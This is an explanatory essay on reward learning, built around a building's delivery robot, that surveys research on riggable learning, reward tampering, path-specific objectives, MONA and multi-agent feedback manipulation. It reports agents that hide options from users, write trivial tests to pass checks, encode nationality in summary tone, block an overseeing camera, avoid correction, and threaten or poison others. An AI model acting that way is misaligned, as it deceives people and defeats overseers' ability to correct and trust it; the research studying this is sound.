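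Asking a less reliable teacher is sometimes more informative, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. In the recommendation problem, the best conference depends on whether papers about applications are worth 8 or 6, when papers about benchmarks are worth 5. A near-perfect professor prefers applications in both cases, so their answers can't distinguish the two. But learning from a less reliable teacher can be slow. The noisy professor in the example prefers applications 50.75% of the time if they are worth 8 and 50.25% if they are worth 6, and it would take about 40,000 answers to tell these apart with reasonable confidence.

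The method assumes that all teachers want the same thing, which causes problems in a population whose members disagree. Freedman and colleagues estimate reliability by giving every teacher the same comparison and measuring how consistently each prefers the better item. Suppose an operator does this with three equally careful residents and assumes that fast delivery is better. One prefers fast by 3 units of reward, one prefers fast by 1, and one prefers quiet by 1. The log-odds of their answers are 3, 1 and −1, so the method rates the first resident as three times as reliable as the second. The third resident looks worse than random, which the model doesn't allow, so the closest fit is someone who answers by tossing a coin. The robot has no reason to ask such a person anything, so it will exclude the third resident because it has mistaken disagreement for noise, even though it has no incentive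 to distort the result.

Freedman and colleagues also warn that if reliability estimates are biased against people of a certain age, education or cultural background, the learner may ask them too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and putting fairness constraints on how the learner distributes its questions.

### When the model of people is wrong

The martingale proof assumes that people answer according to the same likelihoods the robot uses to interpret their answers. If they don't, the average posterior can differ from the prior and can again depend on whom the robot asks.

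Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the two floors always agree. It then expects 5.5 from asking on either floor, so the answers give it no reason to prefer or avoid floor A, and it will ask there if floor A is nearer. It always hears "fast" there, so it always delivers fast and earns a true average of 5.

Training by trial and error can make this worse. A robot that plans with its own model expects a score of 5.5 from asking either floor, but many robots learn from the scores they record instead. After asking floor A, this robot is always certain that fast is the common reward, so it records a score of 10 every time. After asking floor B, it records an average of 5.5. Trial and error would therefore teach it to ask floor A, as it would under the share rule, even though it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

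Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a small error in the model of human behaviour can affect the inferred reward. Their first result is that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes in every state, but whose reward weights the algorithm gets badly wrong. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of weights. The construction is contrived, though, because it changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that appear in the data. In their illustration, a very narrow range of actions becomes a billion times as likely, but only if the true weight is below 0.001.

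Their second result gives a guarantee for better-behaved cases:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of behaviour.

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the weights change. The guarantee requires c to be positive, which roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, raising that reward further never makes the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this condition fails.

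The guarantee is weakest in populations where some people have very strong preferences, because c must then be small. For a noisily rational resident with two options, c can be no larger than p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the resident picks their favourite. The multiplier 2/c is about 10 if the strongest preference the model allows is a 73–27 split, and about 100 if the model allows for people who pick their favourite 98% of the time.

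In simulations, Hong and colleagues found that the error in the learned reward grew no faster than the error in the assumed model of human behaviour, both for people who overestimate their control over events and for people who are short-sighted. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, the reward estimate steadily improved.

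This is good evidence that better models help, but it doesn't cover the delivery robot's case. The researchers combined all ten players into one policy, and the unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad. The data were also fixed in advance, whereas a robot that chooses its own observations might end up, by accident or through training, in the situations where its model is least accurate.

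Another common mistake is to assume that people already know what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning which option is best for them. In almost every case, a robot that ignored this learning left them worse off than having no robot. Modelling the learning usually helped, even if the robot assumed the wrong kind. But learners who mostly repeat the best option so far and occasionally try another at random benefited only when the robot modelled them correctly. A resident who has never tried quiet delivery might similarly choose fast delivery out of habit, so their choice is weak evidence of what they would prefer after a week of each.

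Assistance games also depend on a good model of the person. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* (2025), which helps people build structures in Minecraft, earned ratings close to those of an expert human, but the paper warns that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate can perform poorly with real users. Modeling people is difficult partly because one action is hard to interpret alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the robot's update depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done with other goals. If a resident would say "fast" to get rid of the robot whatever they wanted, the answer gives the robot no information about what they want.

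A more basic objection is that there may be no fact to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one at all. In the delivery example, the operator has defined the common reward as whatever the majority wants, which is a fact as long as each resident has a wish before the robot asks. If some residents make up their minds when asked, and the wording of the question decides their answer, the robot is dividing its probability among candidates that are all false. It could add "no settled wish" as another candidate, but somebody would then have to decide what the robot should do in that case, and evidence about the residents cannot settle that.

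### Hiding things from people while learning correctly

An assistant with an accurate model can still hide things to learn what someone prefers. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* gives the example of a woman choosing between two computers. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so if the assistant displayed them accurately, her choice would reveal only her taste in brands. The assistant, which will later choose computers for her, makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks.

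The martingale argument doesn't rule this out. The trick makes the evidence more informative without pushing the result in either direction, so the assistant's average posterior is the same with or without it. A delivery robot with an uninfluenceable learning process could still lie to residents in the same way, by offering a resident two quiet slots and labelling one of them "fast".

A noisily rational person may also do better with less information. In another of the paper's examples, one of two computer settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The user can learn which setting is better from a short summary, or also learn by how much from a full manual. With the summary, the user compares an expected 4 with 0, chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, the user compares 1 with 0 half the time and gets that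 choice wrong 27% of the time, which lowers the average to 3.86. An assistant that assumes the user is noisily rational will therefore hide the manual. Whether this helps a real user depends on whether their mistakes fit the model, so an error in the model can affect what the robot hides as well as what it learns.

If both sides can send each other messages freely, there is always an optimal solution in which the assistant hides nothing and the person takes what they see at face value. The researchers expect the problem to persist in practice because messages take time and people misunderstand them. They studied only one person and one assistant. In a building, the robot may mislead one resident and benefit only others. An operator should therefore prohibit disguised choices and make it easy for residents to say what they want.

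### Leaving the choice to a schedule or a lottery

A simpler fix is to stop the robot from choosing whom to observe. The operator sets a schedule or picks names at random, and the robot learns only from those people at those times. Because the robot no longer makes this choice, the method doesn't need a model of how that choice would affect the evidence.

Making the learned reward independent of the robot's actions removes the incentive to distort it, but not necessarily the error. Suppose a coin toss decides which floor the delivery robot asks, and the robot still uses the share rule. It becomes certain that fast is the common reward 75% of the time, although the majority wants fast only 50% of the time. The robot can't change the 75%, and if we count the coin toss as part of the world, the learning process meets the definition of uninfluenceable. It is still biased towards floor A, because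 the coin picks each floor equally often even though floor A has three residents and floor B has seven.

Drawing residents instead of floors reduces the bias. If the robot follows the majority of the residents it draws, its chance of getting the split world wrong depends on how many it asks.

| Residents drawn | Chance of wrongly concluding "fast" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 7 | 0% |

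If some residents are more likely than others to be drawn, the operator can correct for it as survey statisticians do, by weighting each answer by one over that person's chance of being drawn. If a coin toss picks the floor and a resident is then drawn at random from it, each person on floor A has a 1/6 chance and each person on floor B a 1/14 chance, so their answers get weights of 6 and 14. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of someone who has no chance of answering, such as a resident who is always out when the robot calls.

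The schedule also has to fix when the questions stop. Suppose the robot asks residents in random order and may stop as soon as "fast" is ahead. In the split world, "fast" takes the lead at some point in 37.5% of the possible orders, even though asking all ten residents would always give 7 to 3 for quiet. A robot that counts votes could therefore bias its result by choosing when to stop, but a Bayesian robot with correct likelihoods couldn't shift its average posterior this way. A lottery also doesn't control what happens to residents before they answer, so a robot that blocks the lift can still affect what they say.

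Choosing whom to ask at random can waste questions. Freedman and colleagues also tested a version of their learner that decided when to ask but was assigned a random professor. It earned less reward and typically failed to identify the best conference. Two of the three professors answered at random or nearly so, which made most of the questions worthless. Residents of a building who are asked about their own deliveries probably differ less in reliability, so choosing among them at random should waste fewer questions.

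The operator can also randomize only part of the choice. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) lets the learner choose the teacher but draws the pairs of items to compare at random. An operator worried about floor A would instead draw residents by lot and let the robot pick the questions. This isn't completely safe either, because the options people compare can change which one wins, as they do with Borda count.

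### Learning what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to turn any learning process into an uninfluenceable one. The operator chooses a default policy π. For each possible world μ, the robot works out which histories the default policy would produce there, and applies the original learning process ρ to those histories:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) P(R | h, ρ).

The reward now depends only on the world. The robot's real actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they don't affect what would have happened under the default policy.

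The researchers explain the idea with an envelope. If the robot's reward function is the one somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the robot can't influence it. If it is the one that will be in the envelope an hour from now, the robot can write its own. If it is the one that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the robot on, the robot can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about its reward function by doing so. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the same counterfactual construction, with a "safe" policy as the default. It presents this and direct learning from user data as two ways to make learning uninfluenceable.

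Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid four squares wide and three high, based on the child who asks a parent for career advice. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting position and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The money gives a reward of 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent adopts the reward function for the career named by the first parent it visits. If it visits neither, it gives each function probability 1/2. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so its reward function is the one for whichever career she would name.

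The researchers trained both agents by trial and error, 1,000 times for each set-up. The true values below count the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent | Value it expects | True value | Counterfactual agent | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | takes the money at once | 9.9 |
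| Both say "doctor" | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, on either career | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because the probability of the banker function becomes 1 only once it hears her answer. In the second, it knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids asking and keeps the probability of the banker function at one half. In the third, its expected value is higher than the counterfactual agent's, but in the half of worlds where the parents disagree, it brings home the wrong thing.

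The third result depends on which parent is the authority. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent's true value would be 5.2 and the counterfactual agent's would be 2.25. The first two results are more robust. The detour to the mother reduces the reward by 0.4 under either reward function, and when both parents say "doctor", taking the money is wrong whichever parent is the authority. The experiment is also very small, with 36 states, and its agents have an exact model of the possible worlds and their probabilities.

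For the delivery robot, choosing the default policy can amount to choosing whose wishes count. The table applies three defaults to the share rule.

| Default policy | Reward in the agreement world | Reward in the split world | What the robot does | True expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask floor B | fast | quiet | asks floor B and does as it says | 5.5 |
| Ask floor A | fast | fast | delivers fast without asking | 5 |
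| Ask everyone | fast | 30% fast, 70% quiet | delivers fast without asking | 5 |

All three processes are uninfluenceable, but only the first gives the majority what it wants. Asking everyone fails as a default because the construction keeps the share rule's flaw, even though it looks like the fairest choice.

The robot also has to estimate what people would have said in circumstances that never occurred. If the default is that nobody switched the robot on, then after a year the robot must predict what residents would want if they had never lived with it. That requires a model of people, with all the risks of the Bayesian repair, and nobody can check the prediction. An operator can avoid the problem by carrying out the default policy, for example by polling every resident before the robot starts work. The robot's actions then can't affect the answers, but the poll leaves out anyone who moves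 in later and anything residents learn from living with the robot.

Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic fix, which adds a correction to the learned reward function after each action so that the average result is the same for all actions. Here F is the fast function and Q is the quiet one. If asking floor B is the default, the correction after asking floor A is (Q − F)/2, which turns F into an equal mix of the two, as Bayes' rule does. If asking floor A is the default, a robot that asks floor B and hears "fast" ends up with (3/2)F − (1/2)Q, which penalises quiet delivery although no resident asked for that. The method also guarantees only that the process is unriggable, so it doesn't rule out the trick of the chess program that swaps its goals and loses on purpose.

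### Corrections while the robot is running

Each of these repairs requires the operator to settle the model of people, the sampling schedule or the default policy in advance. The operator will probably make mistakes and want to correct them later, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that allowing such corrections almost certainly makes the process riggable. For example, if the operator changes the schedule whenever residents complain about it, the robot may gain by provoking complaints about a schedule that favours quiet delivery.

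The warning creates a dilemma because the errors that most need correcting may appear only once the robot is in use. Setting the correction procedure in advance would partly address this. The operator could review the model on set dates, using answers that someone other than the robot has collected from randomly chosen residents. If the robot maximises only its score up to the next review, it has no incentive to influence the outcome of that review, but it also has no incentive to consider anything that happens afterwards. A robot that plans further ahead could treat each correction as evidence about the common reward, but it would then have to model how operators make corrections and how its own behaviour affects them.

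Even a fixed procedure needs definitions, such as what counts as asking, that the robot can't satisfy in some easier way. Armstrong and colleagues leave open how to write such definitions and suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify while the robot is running.

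## Leaving influence over people out of the robot's objective

The repairs in the previous section are meant to keep the robot's actions from affecting what it learns. But a robot that works among people for years will probably change what they want, because they talk to it and get used to it. Some designs don't try to prevent this, and instead change the robot's objective so that it gets no reward for influencing people.

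Suppose the delivery robot can either greet residents today or leave their parcels in silence. Greeting takes time, so the robot loses 1 point if it does so. But residents it has greeted mind its noise less, so the chance that the majority wants fast delivery tomorrow rises from 30% to 60%. Tomorrow the robot will find out what the majority wants and do it, earning the usual 10 points for fast delivery or 1 point for quiet delivery.

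| Today's action | Cost today | Chance that the majority wants fast tomorrow | Expected score tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 30% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Greeting | 1 | 60% | 6.4 | 5.4 |

A robot that maximises the total greets everyone, because it scores more when people want speed. More accurate learning wouldn't remove this incentive, since the robot is already right about what residents will want after it greets them.

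### Scoring plans by the current reward

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a remedy in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite their own code, including their reward functions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* calls it current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. Write Sₜ for the state at step t and Θₜ for the reward function the robot has at that step. At step k, an ordinary learner maximises the expected value of

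Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where the sum runs over all later steps t. It therefore gains if Θₜ becomes easier to satisfy. A current-reward robot maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

instead. It simulates where each plan would lead, scores every step with the reward function it has now, and takes the first action of the best plan. At the next step it does the same with whatever reward function it has by then.

Suppose the majority wants quiet today. Judged by that preference, quiet delivery tomorrow is worth 1 and fast delivery 0. If the robot plans as though it will keep serving today's wishes, it expects a reward of 1 tomorrow whether or not it greets anyone. Greeting would only lower its total reward, so it stays silent. If the majority wants fast delivery the next day, the robot updates its reward function and delivers fast.

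The result is different if the robot predicts that it will obey tomorrow's wishes. Silence is then worth 0.7, because there is a 30% chance that the robot will deliver fast, which is worth 0 by today's standard. Greeting is worth 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The robot now has a reason to stop residents from changing their minds. If a curt remark carried a penalty of 0.2 and ensured that they still wanted quiet tomorrow, it would be worth 0.8, so the robot would be curt.

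*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* illustrates the difference with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's initial reward function favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the robot passes by, and the robot can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary learner changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. A current-reward robot that predicts that its goal will change avoids the user and collects rocks. One that ignores the coming change has no reason to avoid the user or use the tiles, and it collects diamonds as intended. An operator who wants to be able to correct the robot should therefore prefer the one that ignores the change, although the other gives more protection against accidental changes.

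The guarantee assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the rest of the world. This is plausible when the reward function is a file in the robot's memory, but less so when it lies in people's wishes, because people act on them. If residents who have come to like the robot hold the lift for it, parcels arrive sooner, which is better under the robot's current reward function too. A robot that judges plans by that function would then still have a reason to charm residents.

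### Ignoring effects that pass through people's wishes

In the lift example, the objective also needs to leave out the indirect benefits of changing people's wishes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) provide such an objective in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate manipulation. They give political beliefs as an example, and the residents' wishes could also be delicate.

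The operator first chooses a default action, ā, and predicts what the residents' wishes would be after it. The robot then simulates each action it could take, but with the residents' wishes fixed at that prediction. Write U(a, z) for the score when the robot takes action a and the wishes are z, and Z(a) for the wishes that result from a. An ordinary robot maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), whereas a path-specific robot maximises the expected value of

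U(a, Z(ā)).

If silence is the default, the robot assumes a 30% chance that the majority will want fast delivery tomorrow, whatever it does today. Silence is worth 3.7 and greeting is worth 3.7 − 1 = 2.7, so the robot stays silent. The advantage of having someone hold the lift also disappears, because the simulated residents are no fonder of the robot than they would be after a silent delivery.

The robot still responds to people's actual wishes. The researchers show this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent, which scores its plans as though the person will stay put, takes the long way. But if one of its occasional random actions pushes the person into the river, it then takes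 the short way, which is now clear. Similarly, the delivery robot won't try to make residents want speed, but will deliver fast if they come to want it.

The main difficulty is predicting Z(ā). The operator can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how wishes normally develop, or assume that wishes don't change. The counterfactual default policies in the previous section are a version of the first approach, and current-reward optimisation of the third. Experiments alone can't determine the prediction beyond a single step, so the operator needs a simulator or further assumptions. But an error in the prediction doesn't restore the incentive to influence people. If the operator wrongly puts the chance of wanting speed at 50%, silence is worth 5.5 and greeting 4.5, so the robot still loses 1 point by greeting and gains nothing.

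### Short horizons with human approval

A path-specific objective protects only what the operator has identified as delicate. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid having to list everything that might need protection. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains an agent to consider only the reward for its next step. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging how useful each action will be later. At step i the agent chooses the action aᵢ that maximises

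rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't appear in the sum.

With one-day steps and no approval, silence scores 0 and greeting scores −1, so the delivery robot stays silent. If the operator considers greetings good service and awards 2 points for them, greeting scores 1 and the robot greets people. It gets the 2 points whether or not anyone's wishes change afterwards.

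Using the same path test that Everitt and colleagues applied to recommenders, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step, whereas an ordinary agent may. A MONA agent can still have an incentive to control the approval for the current step, for example by convincing the overseer that a bad action is good.

The researchers tested MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning for multi-step reward hacking in three environments. In this kind of hacking, an agent earns a high reward through a plan that takes at least two steps and that its designers wouldn't want. Both methods received the same rewards in each comparison, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited earlier steps with later rewards.

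In the first environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested an already sorted list and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward, but the MONA agent's code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

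The second environment involved loan applications. A language model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In five runs, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinarily trained agent scored more. Both agents kept the penalty for mentioning nationality below 0.002 out of 1, but the ordinary agent had learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers switched the nationalities and nothing else, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change.

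This shows that ordinary training can turn a neutral-looking summary into a hidden signal. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the hiding, because the ordinary agent still put the information into the tone in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training.

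The third environment was a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and a camera would then end the episode. An agent that planned far ahead instead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in only one, and MONA training also corrected a policy that initially always blocked the camera. Less accurate approval made the task harder to learn, but even when the approval was very noisy, the researchers could find a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without blocking the camera.

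MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary. The delivery operator could make the same mistake by approving today's greetings according to tomorrow's scores. That would add 6.4 for greeting and 3.7 for silence, restoring the robot's old incentive.

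The method also misses good plans that the overseer can't foresee, and the researchers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. It doesn't stop bad actions that earn reward within one step, such as telling people what they want to hear. None of the environments contained people whose wishes could change, so the experiments support using the method to prevent influence over people's wishes only by analogy.

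### When wishes change and there is no fixed fact to learn

These designs compare the robot's plans with wishes that somebody has chosen as the standard, such as today's wishes or those that would follow a default action. If people's wishes change through living with the robot, it isn't obvious which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary model a set of cognitive states θ, which cover anything that affects how a person judges the robot's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and a transition function

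T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′.

The same step can be good under one θ and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's recommender is an example, because no way of choosing videos is best both for Bob as he was and for Bob after he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Making θ part of the state and writing one large reward function doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which θ that function uses to evaluate each step.

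The mathematics doesn't determine this choice either. The numbers that describe Bob could also describe a patient who hates physiotherapy at first and later values it. Many people would approve of influencing the patient but not Bob, although the formal problem is identical.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
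| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections from before the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early wishes or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Can still reward harmful changes, and can't count improvements the system brings about |
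| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave the development of their wishes unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Still permits quick manipulation, and limits planning |
| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

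The approach of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* has been classed as initial reward, and path-specific objectives as natural shifts reward. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a problem with both. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he won't pursue it unless his assistant encourages him. Once he is a poet, he will hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant should follow his original wishes, which means making him a poet and keeping him one. Natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because his wishes wouldn't change without the assistant.

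A myopic objective, which has a short horizon, removes the incentive only for influence that is slow to raise reward. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple problems, a system that maximises real-time reward with a long enough horizon will always choose influence if the influenced person's average reward is higher in the long run. But clickbait raises engagement immediately and damages trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon chooses it, while one with a longer horizon may not. The same problem limits the protection MONA's short horizon can provide.

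ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal, where UD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, the designer chooses one that no change can improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. In the greeting example, silent service counts as inaction. The table shows both actions' scores under each standard, first when greeting subtracts 1 point, then when residents' enjoyment of it also adds 1.5 points.

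| Standard | Silence | Greeting | Greeting that residents enjoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting quiet | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Wanting fast | 3 | 5 | 6.5 |

Plain greeting fails because it is worse than silence for someone who wants quiet. Greeting that people enjoy passes, even though it changes what they want, because it is better by both standards.

This rule is attractive for a robot that can't avoid changing the people around it, but it is strict. In Bob's case it permits only inaction. If an operator applied the test to each of the ten residents separately, one person who might come to dislike greetings could be enough to forbid them. The rule also requires a definition of inaction, which is hard to give once residents have come to rely on the robot. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows every reward function a person might have and how each one arises. The objectives conflict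 even with that knowledge, which makes the results more discouraging. They doubt that there is a single correct objective, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without one, and hope that AI systems can too.

### Influence without an incentive

A robot with no incentive to influence people can still influence them. If residents enjoy the greeting as in the last table, the path-specific robot expects 0.5 + 3.7 = 4.2 from greeting and 3.7 from silence, so it greets them for today's enjoyment. The greeting still raises the chance that they want fast delivery tomorrow from 30% to 60%, though the robot's objective doesn't reward that change.

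Farquhar, Carey and Everitt found the same thing in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten topics. The simulation assumed that users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Taking changes in their interests out of the objective slowed those changes without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop them. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate ones caused more, even when the system had no incentive to change users' interests, because they showed users the same topics more often.

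Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the system's ordinary behaviour is unlikely to do harm, a condition the researchers call stability. They compare something stable but manipulable to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hold on to them under pressure from many directions. But stability is hard to prove, and it fails if the content people find most interesting would also radicalise them.

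One reply is that operators can monitor side effects separately. They could compare residents' wishes with those in a similar building that has no robot, and change the service if the two diverge. Monitoring should work better on a robot with no incentive to cause the divergence, because that robot also has no reason to hide it. But operators should keep the monitor's findings out of the robot's reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that using ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent to satisfy a monitor may teach it to avoid detection, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria.

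The reply seems right for gradual changes that the operator can reverse. It is less convincing for changes that are hard to undo, since monitoring detects a change only after it has begun. Monitoring can show that residents now want faster deliveries than people in the other building, but the operator still has to decide whether that is a harm or just the result of the residents having a robot they like.

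## Several robots that learn from the same people

Suppose that instead of sharing one robot, each of the ten residents has an assistant that learns from them and acts for them. One resident hates noise in the corridor, and the assistant next door is noisy because its owner asks for fast delivery. The first resident's assistant could make the corridor quieter by jamming the neighbour's intercom whenever the neighbour asks for speed. The neighbour's assistant would then learn the wrong reward function even if its learning process were uninfluenceable, because that property only prevents a robot's own actions from affecting what it learns.

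### Corrupting someone else's feedback

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) calls this problem neglected, because earlier work considered a single agent that manipulates the person it learns from. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) still studies the single-agent case. It trains language models on simulated user feedback, which can reward a model for manipulating vulnerable users. The assistant in the corridor gains by changing what a different assistant learns from a different person, rather than by changing its own owner's feedback.

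Francis Rhys Ward had described the incentive a year earlier with a causal influence diagram. Call the manipulator's team M and the target's team T, each made up of a person and an assistant. In the slides for his talk *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2021) looks for the path

assistant M's action → person T's feedback → assistant T's action → team M's reward.

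This path allows assistant M to have a control incentive over both the feedback and the other assistant's action. Ward also requires a path from assistant M's action to team T's reward, so that the interference matters to the target. But a useful tip to the neighbour would meet both conditions. In a longer post with the same title as the 2022 paper, Ward (2022) therefore counts influence as manipulation only if it leaves the target worse off, and as cooperation if it leaves the target better off.

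### The vaccine game

Ward's main example reuses the payoffs of the paperclips and staples in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' assistance game. Two people each have an assistant that makes vaccines of two types. Person j has a weight θ_j between 0 and 1 on type one, and their team's reward is

R_j = θ_j N₁ + (1 − θ_j) N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of vaccines of each type. Each person knows their own weight, but the assistants don't. The people first state which type they prefer. Both assistants hear both statements, and then make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each.

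Assistant M can also interfere before the target speaks. In the post, it can poison her so that she gives no feedback. In the paper, it can commit to destroying all the vaccines unless she says what it wants her to say.

Ward and colleagues don't give payoffs for particular weights, but we can work some out if each assistant makes its own batch and both batches count towards both rewards. Suppose the manipulator's owner has a weight of 0.8 on type one and the target has a weight of 0.2.

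| What happens | Assistant M makes | Assistant T makes | Reward of team M | Reward of team T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 90 of type one | 90 of type two | 90 | 90 |
| Poison silences the target | 90 of type one | 50 of each | 122 | 68 |
| The target gives in to the threat | 90 of type one | 90 of type one | 144 | 36 |
| Assistant M carries out the threat | nothing that survives | nothing that survives | 0 | 0 |

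After the poisoning, assistant T has no evidence about its owner, so it makes the mixture, which is worth 50 for any weight. Making 90 of one type would be worth only 45 on average. The threat works because the target prefers 36 to 0. Assistant M must be able to commit to the threat, because carrying it out would leave its own team with nothing, and without a commitment the target could assume M was bluffing.

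In this game, assistant M serves its owner perfectly. The rewards count only vaccines, so being poisoned doesn't in itself lower anyone's reward. Most owners would presumably object to the poisoning, but ordinary concern for the other person may not be enough to prevent the threat. The threat moves 54 points from one team to the other, so the manipulator's owner would still benefit from it unless they valued the target's reward as much as their own.

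### The shared value prior

Ward's remedy is the shared value prior, a starting assumption that all people's reward functions are similar. Partial pooling uses a similar assumption to improve estimates, but Ward uses it to give an assistant a reason not to interfere with other people. If another person's wishes resemble those of the assistant's owner, that person's honest behaviour is evidence about the assistant's own goal, and corrupting the behaviour destroys that evidence.

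In the vaccine game, θ_M and θ_T are assumed to differ by less than some small ε, and Ward and colleagues show that ε ≤ 1/18 is small enough. The mixture is always worth 50, and 90 vaccines of type one are worth 90θ, so the mixture is better if θ is below 5/9. By symmetry, it is better than 90 of type two if θ is above 4/9. If the two people state different preferences, their weights are on opposite sides of 1/2 and less than 1/18 apart, so both weights are between 4/9 and 5/9 and the mixture is best for both people. Assistant M can find this out only if the target speaks honestly.

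For example, suppose the weights are 0.52 and 0.48. If the target is honest and both assistants use the prior, each makes 50 of each type and team M gets 100 points. If assistant M uses a threat to make her say "type one", both assistants make 90 of type one and team M gets 180 × 0.52 = 93.6, which is 6.4 fewer points than without the threat. If she had wanted type one anyway, the threat would have changed nothing, so under this assumption it never helps.

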